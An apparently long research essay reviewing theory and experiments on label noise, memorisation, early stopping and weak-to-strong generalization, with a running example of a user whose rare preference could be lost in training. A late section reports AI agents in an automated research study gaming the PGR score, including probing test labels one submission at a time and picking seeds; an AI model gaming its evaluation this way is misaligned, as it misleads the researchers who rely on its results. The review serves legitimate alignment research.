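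*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation in machine learning, notes that a model memorises mislabelled rare examples as strongly as useful ones, so we can't tell whether an example is useful or mislabelled from how strongly the model memorises it.

### Early stopping as protection against wrong labels

Early stopping can keep a network from fitting much of the noise in its labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a version of this in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assumed that the inputs fall into tightly packed clusters of roughly equal size, that all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label, and that some of the given labels are wrong. Early in training, the network predicts the correct label for every training input, including those that were mislabelled. The number of steps this takes is at most on the order of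 the number of clusters.

The proof requires a wide enough network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, where gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. It also requires the share of wrong labels in each cluster to be at most an eighth of the smallest gap between label values. This allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong when the only labels are −1 and 1, but less than 3% when there are ten labels evenly spaced over the same range.

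The proof works because the difference between the correct labels and the network's outputs lies in directions that the network learns quickly, while the label errors lie in directions that it learns slowly. Li and colleagues also proved that the weights must move far from their starting values to fit different labels on two nearly identical inputs, and that they must move farther the closer the inputs are.

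Their experiments go well beyond the theorem's conditions. They trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after replacing up to half of the labels with random ones. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly and did worse on new images. When they stopped training early, its predictions on the training images matched the true labels close to 100% of the time, even with half of the labels replaced. The separation was less clear on CIFAR-10 photographs. After early stopping, the network's losses on clean and corrupted examples were roughly separable with 30% of the labels randomised, but began to overlap at 50%.

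*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found a similar sequence on CIFAR-10. The network first learned to predict other labels for the mislabelled training examples, so its accuracy measured against their wrong labels fell. It then memorised the wrong labels, and that accuracy rose to 100%.

This protection could harm Ana, because the theorem assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same correct answer. If her messages are in the same cluster as strangers' requests for comfort and make up 1% of it, her labels look like corrupted ones, and the network learns the strangers' answer instead. The theorem would protect her only if the model placed her messages in their own cluster and that cluster were about as large as the others.

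### Why rare cases can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare (a long tail), so some appear exactly once in a sample. If the other data give no way to predict the label of such an example, the model can fit the label only by memorising it. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised a label if it predicts that label after training with the example and probably would not have done so without it.

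Whether memorising the example helps depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1 in n of all cases, similar cases will turn up, and remembering the label improves the predictions on them. If it is far rarer, the label is useless. A learner can't distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless labels to get the useful ones.

Feldman proved that when a learner doesn't fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation, its expected error rises, and that the total increase over all such examples can be large. He takes 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and draws 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%,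 and one that doesn't fit these single examples does about 7 percentage points worse. Each rare case has little effect on the average error, but together they account for a substantial part of it. This weakens the idea that a developer who cares only about average accuracy can ignore exceptions.

The argument extends to noisy labels if the label on a single example is still more likely to be right than any alternative. The accuracy a model loses by not fitting that label then shrinks in proportion to that margin. A model also loses almost no accuracy by not fitting one-of-a-kind examples, even if there are many, when the data have no subpopulations with frequencies near 1 in n.

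Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example and so prevents the model from memorising it. In work Feldman cites on images of house numbers, the same model reached 82.7% accuracy with private training and 92.8% with normal training. Other studies he cites found that private models fail mostly on unusual examples and lose more accuracy on less well represented groups. Private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Feldman's later work with Chiyuan Zhang provides more direct evidence. They identified the examples that image classifiers had memorised, some mislabelled and others just unusual. Removing these examples from training lowered accuracy significantly. In many cases, one memorised training image accounted for the correct prediction on a similar-looking test image.

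The two results are compatible because they describe different data. In Li and colleagues' clusters, each odd label has many neighbours that reveal the right answer. Feldman's single examples have no such neighbours, and he agrees that memorising a mislabelled example can do harm when its subpopulation is well represented. Which result applies to Ana depends on whether the model treats her as an unusual member of a large group or as a small group of her own. In the first case, early stopping erases her exception. In the second, fitting her one rated conversation is the best policy, provided the rating is probably right and what the model learns from it carries over to her other conversations.

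Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, found a counterpart to Feldman's result in kernel regression. They studied tasks in which both the eigenvalues and the target's components shrink according to a power law, so no sharp cutoff separates the main pattern from the details. For many such tasks, including standard image tasks, a model can come close to the lowest possible test error only if its training error is far below its test error. But fitting the labels closely does harm if they are noisy enough. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, makes the same reservation about memorisation and adds that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. People's ratings of chatbot answers are probably much noisier than photograph labels, so I would not assume that the image results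 apply to them.

### How well the formulas predict real data

The learned-fraction formula requires the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on real data, and finding them usually takes a large numerical calculation. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to approximate them for images, from the directions in which the images vary most and the variance along each. The eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family, in those directions. Each eigenvalue is approximately the product of the variances of the directions that its polynomial multiplies together, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

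For example, a pattern that multiplies two directions with variances of 0.1 and 0.01 has an eigenvalue of 0.001 times the constant for degree two. Patterns that combine several features, or use features that vary little, therefore need more data. Ana's exception combines two features, since it applies when a message asks for comfort and is hers.

With this approximation, Karkada and colleagues predicted how the test error of kernel regression falls as the training set grows to about 10,000 images. The predictions closely matched experiments on three image collections, for tasks such as telling cars from ships or odd house numbers from even ones. They also trained ordinary networks, whose internal features changed during training, using one polynomial at a time as the target. The eigenvalues still predicted the order of learning, but training time scaled as one over the square root of the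 eigenvalue. In the running example, Ana's exception would take 10 times as long to learn as the rule, compared with 100 times under a fixed kernel.

The approximation fails when the kernel is too narrow, meaning that training on one input affects only very similar inputs. For some kernels, it also fails when the data vary in too few directions. It was less accurate on handwritten digits, and even less accurate on a table of mushroom characteristics, because these data are further from a Gaussian distribution. Karkada and colleagues did not test it on language.

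Their method also requires knowing the target. To predict the learning curves, they first estimated the size of each component from 80,000 correctly labelled images, several times as many as the models trained on. A developer who has only noisy ratings can't measure the components of the intent this way, and the smallest ones are the hardest to measure.

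## When a stronger model can correct its supervisor's errors: the theory

Collecting more ratings averages out random errors, but a supervisor that is a limited model makes the same mistakes every time, and a student that fits its labels perfectly copies all of them. Still, a stronger student is sometimes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-sized model and named this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

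The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR). A student trained on the supervisor's labels closes some of the gap in performance between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, and PGR is the share it closes. If the supervisor's error is 0.2, the weakly supervised student's is 0.05, and a student trained on true labels makes no errors, PGR is 75%. Even a high PGR doesn't show which parts of the intent the student has kept, and in the simplest theory the student improves by not learning some of what is in the supervisor's labels.

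### A small network supervising a large one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes almost every advantage the student could have except size. Both models are random feature networks, which have two layers and fixed random weights into the hidden units. Training adjusts only how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. Both models draw their hidden units from the same distribution, but the supervisor has few and the student has very many. Neither is pretrained.

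The supervisor trains first, on unlimited correct labels, until it fits them as well as its units allow, so its remaining error comes only from its small size. The student then trains on unlimited inputs with the supervisor's outputs as labels, starting from zero and stopping early. Its kernel is fixed, so the formula for gradient flow applies. By time t, the student reproduces a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of each component of the supervisor's output, whether it is right or wrong.

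The student therefore improves on the supervisor if the supervisor's errors lie mostly in small-eigenvalue components. In these networks they do, because each hidden unit responds to a random mixture of patterns, so the units the supervisor combines to produce the main pattern also add bits of many others. With enough units it could cancel the unwanted bits, but a small network can't, and what remains is spread over a very large number of small-eigenvalue patterns. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in the settings they study, nearly all of the supervisor's error lies in these components once the supervisor is wide enough.

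Suppose the intent is only the broad rule, with size 1, and the supervisor's error is 0.2. The error left by a best fit is uncorrelated with the fit, which determines how the 0.2 divides. The supervisor reproduces 0.8 of the rule, so the missing part contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the error, and unrelated clutter with a mean square of 0.16 contributes the rest. The supervisor doesn't reproduce more of the rule because that would also add more clutter.

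Now add Ana's exception, with size 0.1, and suppose the supervisor gets it exactly right. The rule has eigenvalue 1, as before, and both the clutter and the exception have eigenvalue 0.01:

| Student's training time | Share of the supervisor's rule copied | Share of the clutter and of Ana's exception copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.050 |
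| 20 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.105 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.198 |

The best time to stop is around t = 8, when the student's error is a quarter of the supervisor's. By then the student has dropped 92% of the clutter and 92% of Ana's exception, although the supervisor had the exception right. The student drops the same share of both whenever training stops, because they have the same eigenvalue.

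Medvedev and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the whole intent lies in the student's large-eigenvalue components, so everything the supervisor produces elsewhere is an error. Their theorems show how much a student gains by dropping small-eigenvalue components that contain nothing of value, but don't establish whether those components of human feedback contain anything of value.

Choosing the stopping time is also difficult. Training should stop after the student has learned the slowest component of the intent but before it has learned much of the supervisor's error, which requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the two. A developer can't find that time by comparing the student with the supervisor's labels, because the agreement keeps improving until the student has copied everything. Medvedev and colleagues used the true labels to find the best time in their simulations.

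### How much the student can gain

The first main result covers ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and targets that are the sum of a linear function and a polynomial with only even powers. As the supervisor gets wider, PGR approaches 100%. With more than 200 input dimensions, the student's error also shrinks at least as fast as roughly the 1.49th power of the supervisor's error. This exponent depends on the assumption that replacing the eigenfunctions' values with Gaussian variables doesn't change the average error, which is much like the approximation Simon and colleagues used for learned fractions.

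The second result needs no such assumption. It covers linear networks whose inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others, with a target that depends only on the few. The student's error then shrinks about as fast as the square of the supervisor's. Simulations agreed with both results. With 32 input dimensions, supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a ReLU student of 16,384 units, the exponent relating the student's error to the supervisor's was higher than 1.49. In the linear case it was very close to 2. In both cases the gain shrank when the student trained for too long.

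For a supervisor error of 0.2, the two powers give student errors of 0.091 and 0.04. These correspond to PGRs of 55% and 80% if a student trained on true labels would make no errors. The numbers are only a guide, because the theorems allow for constant factors that can be large. One version for linear networks states its constant, and guarantees only that the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the supervisor's. For a supervisor error of 0.2, this allows a student error of 4, while a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

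Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. If L is the supervisor's error, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

and this is never less than ¾L². For L = 0.2, the simpler bound is 0.03 and the sharper one is 0.034.

| Supervisor's error | Lower limit on the student's error | Upper limit on PGR |
|---|---|---|
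| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |

A good supervisor can therefore have a much better student, but a supervisor that barely beats always answering zero can't have a good one.

The limit arises because neither model could fit its own training labels better by scaling its output down. The student's function therefore lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor's function, and training from zero never takes it outside this ball, however long training lasts. The supervisor's function likewise lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the intent. The expression above is the squared distance from the intent to the nearest point of the student's ball. This argument holds whatever features the student has, so better features don't help it past the limit. A chain of students, each learning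 from the last, faces a similar limit.

Human supervisors may not have this property. Suppose a rater's answers equal the intent plus errors unrelated to it. Scaling down every answer would make the rater more accurate, so the theorem doesn't apply. A student that filtered out all the errors would match the intent exactly.

The limit also applies to squared error, which penalizes an answer with the right sign but the wrong size. A student that keeps 0.8 of the rule and nothing else has an error of 0.04, yet it ranks every pair of answers correctly. This may be why David Wu and Anant Sahai, who studied classification, could prove that under certain conditions a student becomes perfectly accurate when its supervisor's labels are close to random guesses. A reward model mainly has to rank answers, so the wrong scale would do little harm. But rescaling can't correct the balance between components.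 If a model has learned 0.95 of the rule and 0.17 of Ana's exception, scaling up its outputs increases both by the same factor.

### One large component and one small one

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same set-up but allows the intent to have a large and a small component with different eigenvalues. It also obtains sharper results for ReLU networks.

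The components here are spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns on a sphere. Each has a degree, which is higher for patterns that vary more rapidly. With d input dimensions, there are on the order of d^k patterns of degree k, each with an eigenvalue on the order of 1/d^(k+1). A supervisor with d^α hidden units can represent patterns of degree below α well but can barely represent those of higher degree.

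For a single component with eigenvalue λ and size 1, their formula for the supervisor's error is L = ν / (λ + ν). The number ν is the same for every component and falls as the supervisor gets wider. The rest, λ / (λ + ν), has the same form as the learned fraction when data are limited, and these fractions add up to the number of hidden units instead of the number of examples. The student's error on the component at time t is

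(L + (1 − L) exp(−λt))² + L(1 − L) H(t)

where H(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the student copies the supervisor's clutter. Once the student has learned the component, the first term is L². For L = 0.2 the total is then 0.04 + 0.16 H(t), the same division of the error as in the example with the rule.

If the intent is a pattern of a single degree k, stopping training at the best time makes the student's error proportional to the square of the supervisor's, for both ReLU and linear networks. This requires a supervisor with more than about d^k units, whereas the upper bound of Medvedev and colleagues shows an improvement in this setting only above about d^(2k) units.

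These results depend on a universality assumption. Oliveira and Paquette derived their formulas for features with Gaussian coordinates, and they assume the formulas also describe ReLU networks on a sphere. Specifically, they assume the ratio of actual to predicted error approaches 1 as d grows, for both models and at the stopping times they consider. They haven't proved this, but the assumption is reasonable because the formulas closely matched simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, and related results exist for models trained in a single stage.

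**When the supervisor can't represent the small component.** In the first example, the intent has a dominant component of degree 2 and a small one of degree 4, whose mean square is proportional to 1/d. The supervisor has d³ units, so it learns the dominant component and almost none of the small one. The supervisor's error is proportional to 1/d, and so is the student's, even when training stops at the best possible time. In the case that Oliveira and Paquette plot, half of the supervisor's error comes from fitting the dominant component imperfectly and half from missing the small one. The student can remove only the first half, so as d grows it can at best halve the error.

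The supervisor's average error gives little warning of this. It approaches zero as d grows, simply because the missing component becomes small.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What Makes a Strong Model?* for linear models that learn from a limited number of noisy examples. They show that if the student can represent some part of the intent but the supervisor can't, a student trained on the supervisor's labels has a permanent error, even with unlimited data. The supervisor's labels contain none of that part, so a student that fits them well learns to leave it out, although it would learn that part from true labels.

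They also describe how the student improves elsewhere. It inherits all of the supervisor's error in the components it has learned, but only a small fraction of the error in the others. Again, their guarantee that the student does better than the supervisor assumes that no part of the intent lies in the slow components.

In the second example, the supervisor has d⁵ units, enough to represent both degrees, and the small component has a mean square proportional to 1/d⁵. Oliveira and Paquette prove that the student improves by a factor that grows as a power of d, provided training stops after the student has learned the highest degree in the intent and before it reaches the degrees at the edge of what the supervisor can represent. This guarantee holds for components of any size.

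But the improvement is less than quadratic. The supervisor's error is proportional to 1/d³ and the best student's to 1/d⁵, so the student's error scales as the supervisor's to the power 5/3. A quadratic improvement would give 1/d⁶. Either component on its own would allow this, but together they need different stopping times, because the supervisor also produces some degree-4 clutter while fitting the dominant component. The student copies this clutter at the same rate as it learns the small degree-4 component.

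The best student learns a fraction w / (w + A) of the degree-4 patterns, where w is the mean square of the small component and A is the mean square of the degree-4 clutter. The same rule applies to random noise in the labels. In the plotted case w and A are equal, so the best student stops after learning half of the small component.

With d = 100 and constant factors ignored, the supervisor's error is one in a million and the best student's is one in ten billion. By the same formulas, a student that stops before learning any of the small component has an error of about w. That is only twice the best possible value of w/2 and still roughly ten thousand times smaller than the supervisor's error, so this student looks very successful when judged by average error.

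Oliveira and Paquette give a general condition for stopping this early. The student still improves by a growing factor exactly when the part of the intent it has missed is negligible compared with the supervisor's error. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore work very well on average while the student loses every component of the intent that is small compared with that error, which puts components like Ana's exception most at risk.

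### Students that start from pretrained weights

The limit of Medvedev and colleagues applies to a student whose output starts at zero, including one that has excellent pretrained features but learns its output weights from scratch. It doesn't apply if training starts from pretrained output weights, or if a penalty keeps the student close to a pretrained model. In the extreme case, the pretrained student is already better than the supervisor and needs no training. They give the example of a teacher who speaks no Chinese explaining to a Chinese speaker how to pronounce the names of Chinese colleagues.

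If the student starts from a pretrained model, early stopping keeps small-eigenvalue components near their pretrained values instead of near zero. By time t, each component has moved a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the way from its starting value to the supervisor's. Suppose the pretrained model already applies 0.7 of Ana's exception and the supervisor ignores it. The student still applies 0.65 of it at t = 8 and 0.57 at t = 20, but less than 0.01 at t = 500. Early stopping therefore helps preserve the exception in this student, although it kept the student that started at zero from learning it.

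Developers normally fine-tune language models from pretrained weights, so the limit probably has little direct bearing on them. But it suggests that if a student does much better than the limit allows, and its supervisor is of the kind the theorem covers, the extra accuracy must depend on what was in the student before the supervisor's labels arrived.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can outperform its supervisor in networks whose hidden features change during training. Their target has an easy component and a hard one. The supervisor starts from random weights and, after one step of gradient descent, has learned only the easy component. The student already has the hard component from pretraining, and after one step on the supervisor's labels it has both. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in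 an unfamiliar language, where the student already knows how to reason and learns vocabulary and grammar from the supervisor. They add that training too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard component.

They assume that pretraining supplies the hard component because many tasks share it. That is plausible for reasoning and widely held values, but much less so for one person's wishes. Pretraining may well teach a model that some people are tired of hearing about therapy, but not that Ana is one of them.

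### Other explanations of the improvement

Early stopping and ridge penalties are both forms of regularization, which restricts how closely a model fits its labels. Moniri and Hassani also studied ridge penalties and found that if the supervisor's penalty was too weak, a student with a suitable penalty can often do better, because it can remove some of the noise the supervisor picked up from its own training labels. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty never does better. When the penalty was too strong, the labels the supervisor gives the student lack the information needed to correct its errors.

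However, Moniri and Hassani show that a student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty if the student's penalty is better suited to the task, for example because pretraining has shaped it to favor the relevant direction in the data. The student never beat that supervisor when the direction its penalty favored was only weakly related to the true one.

In another account, the student improves because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette attribute this account to Moses Charikar and colleagues, who define the misfit as the student's error measured against the supervisor's labels. Under their assumptions, the student's true error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.2 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.05. The argument works if the student can represent the intent but not the mistakes.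 If the student can't represent Ana's exception and the supervisor gets it right, some of their disagreement is a new mistake by the student.

Hunter Lang and colleagues explain that a student can correct a wrong label if many similar inputs have correct labels and the student tends to give similar inputs the same answer. This is close to what Li and colleagues proved about early stopping on clustered data. Ana faces the same danger here if the student treats her conversations as similar to strangers' conversations.

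Two further theories concern the internal representations of the two models. Dong and colleagues find that the student inherits the supervisor's random errors along directions that both models represent. Along directions that only the supervisor represents, those errors shrink to a fraction equal to the dimension of the student's feature space divided by the number of examples. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, 1% would remain. Xue and colleagues relate the improvement to how much of what the supervisor's representation misses is contained in the student's. In both theories, a student with a different representation can improve more than one that is a larger copy of the supervisor.

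Shin and colleagues describe how a student can learn patterns that its supervisor doesn't recognise. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor recognises, and a hard one, which it doesn't. The supervisor labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. In the everyday example, raters might recognise Ana's exception only when she writes "please don't suggest therapy". If those messages also share a style or a user profile, the student could learn to recognise her from that and apply the exception when she doesn't repeat the request. This requires enough messages with both patterns, and the student must not also fit the wrong ratings on messages with only the hard pattern.

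Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same model. Most of the accounts describe how a student removes errors. Only pretraining and overlapping patterns give it a way to get right what the supervisor leaves out.

### Feedback as a channel with an error floor

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) treats human supervision as a channel, a process that turns the right answer into a signal and may lose information on the way. The paper argues that if a student learns about the right answer only through this channel, and the channel loses something the task needs, no student can get its error below a certain level, even with a larger model, more data of the same kind or better optimization.

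The most convincing version concerns cases where the feedback is the same whichever answer is right. Suppose raters apply the general rule to everyone, and one user in ten is like Ana. The ratings are then the same whether or not a user wants advice. If the student has no other information, its best policy is to follow the majority, and it will be wrong for one user in ten. In general, if two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p of being right and produce identical feedback, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

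This is compatible with weak-to-strong generalization, because the floor isn't the same as the supervisor's error rate. If each rating is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of many ratings on the same question is almost always right, so the ratings together contain nearly all the information. Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the limits of language. With squared loss and unlimited data, though, noise that averages to zero doesn't change the best-fitting function, so it shouldn't contribute to a floor.

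His general theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its conclusion mostly restates one of his assumptions. He assumes that every model that fits the feedback best is worse on the true task by at least some fixed amount, and concludes that a model trained to fit the feedback will be worse by at least that amount. For RLHF, he claims that any bias that varies between policies must lead to a worse policy. That is false as stated, since raters might exaggerate the merits of the policy that is already best, and optimizing their ratings would still select it.

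The experiments don't add much support. On a public set of human preferences, the reward models trained only on human choices agreed with people on about 40% to 44% of test pairs. This is below the 50% expected from chance, which suggests a problem with the set-up more than a limit of human feedback. In a test on school mathematics problems, a reward model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Adding a check of the final answer against the known solution raised this to 100% when the check had enough weight, as one would expect, since the check uses the right answer.

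The test does illustrate the useful part of the argument: a floor is specific to one source of information, and another source can lower or remove it. Rodriguez Dominguez has in mind non-human checks such as running a program or looking up a fact. But no program can check whether Ana wants to hear about therapy, so that information has to come from her or from what the model already knows about people like her.

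## Experiments with language models trained by weaker supervisors

The theories above mostly describe linear models or small networks. Experiments on language models give a better idea of how much a student improves in practice. But nearly all of them report a single average score, so it is hard to tell which parts of the intent the student kept.

### A small language model supervising a large one

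Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of a dataset with correct labels. This supervisor labelled the other half, and a larger model then trained on its labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student closes. The researchers used three kinds of task:

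| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others), as yes-or-no questions | Above 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that gives weight to the student's own predictions |
| Chess puzzles: find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
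| Reward modelling: predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to learning what people value, and it is where the students recovered the least of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not have a readily available representation of which reply people would prefer. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. This fits the theories in which the student's improvement depends on what it has already learned.

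### Giving weight to the student's own predictions

The remedy for the language datasets was a confidence loss. Let f(x) be the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) the supervisor's. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls f(x) towards f_w(x). The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture instead:

(1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × (1 if f(x) is above a threshold, otherwise 0)

The threshold adjusts so that half of each batch lies above it, because the datasets had about as many yes answers as no. The weight α rises from 0 during the first fifth of training and ends at 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it did not help on some datasets.

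Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.2 that a reply should recommend a therapist, and the student gives 0.9, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student hardly changes its answer. This helps if the supervisor is wrong. But if the message comes from Ana and the supervisor has her exception right, the same formula stops the student from learning it, because the loss doesn't distinguish a supervisor's mistake from a correct exception that the student doesn't know.

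The large gain may also depend on the models and data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with the confidence loss, using GPT-2 to supervise four newer open models. The average PGR with ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 3% to 30%, and the confidence loss was slightly worse for all four models, though it helped in the image models.

### Which errors the student copies

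Burns and colleagues found that students overfit to their supervisors' errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell. On the language datasets, stopping at the peak of true accuracy, which can only be found with the true labels, gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. Stopping based on agreement with held-out supervisor labels gained only about 5 of those points. This agrees with the theory of early stopping, in which the right time to stop can't be determined from the supervisor's labels.

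Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of them. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

The kind of error in the labels affects how well students learn, as does the number of errors. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing enough correct labels to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. In different versions, they changed labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the prompts where the ceiling model was most or least sure of the right answer. PGR varied greatly between these versions on the three datasets they tested. Students trained with random errors often kept improving throughout training, but students trained with errors on the longest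 prompts learned those errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's.

A simpler experiment on science questions separates random from systematic error more clearly. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features a language model had extracted from each question, and the supervisor was a classifier that used only the first few. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. As expected, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

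The main results may not apply to human supervisors, because a large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, so that copying it was trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

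A student model that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the large model's internal features, using correct labels. Averaged over several datasets, the classifier reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the model. A component of intent missing from a model's answers might sometimes be recoverable with a modest number of accurate labels, although nobody has shown this for a rare exception.

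### AI agents that search for better methods

In 2026, AI agents devised methods that achieved a much higher PGR than human researchers had reached on the same task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models' main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

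Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in another five days, for about $18,000. The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to other tasks, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 94% at checking mathematical answers and 47% at checking code. The second reached 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

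The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's production training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. It had a PGR of 78% on the original task, so the result doesn't show whether the method that reached 97% would have worked. Wen and colleagues think the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels, at least when measured in the simple way they used.

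The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even legitimate methods could overfit the test set. The results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 97% figure.

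Several of the successful methods would handle exceptions badly. One, called Overlap Density, has a PGR of 75% and trains on only half of the examples, favouring those that lie in well-populated regions of the student's internal features and have the same labels as their nearest neighbours. As with early stopping on clustered data, Ana's correct labels would look like mistakes, and the method would probably discard them unless the student's features already grouped her messages together. Another method gives very little weight to examples where the supervisor's label conflicts with a direction in the student's features that seems to track the truth. Discarding odd labels raises average accuracy when most of them are mistakes, and PGR gives the agents no reason to look for the correct ones.

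In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had agents work on known alignment failures. It acknowledged that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Accepted methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### Confident errors in safety training

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) examined where students go wrong as well as how often. The study used two public datasets of human choices between replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was one with 8 billion. There were four training pipelines. The supervisor learned from human choices, either by fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by RLHF, and the student learned from the supervisor's choices, either by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning.

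For each pair of replies, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the reply people preferred and to the other reply, then converted the difference into a confidence in the preferred reply between 0 and 1. A confidence below 0.5 counts as an error. Their main measure is the share of the student's errors in which the student's confidence is below 0.25 while the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. In these cases, the student's confidence strongly favors the wrong reply, while the supervisor's doesn't strongly favor either. They call this blind-spot deception, although it requires no intent to deceive.

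| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

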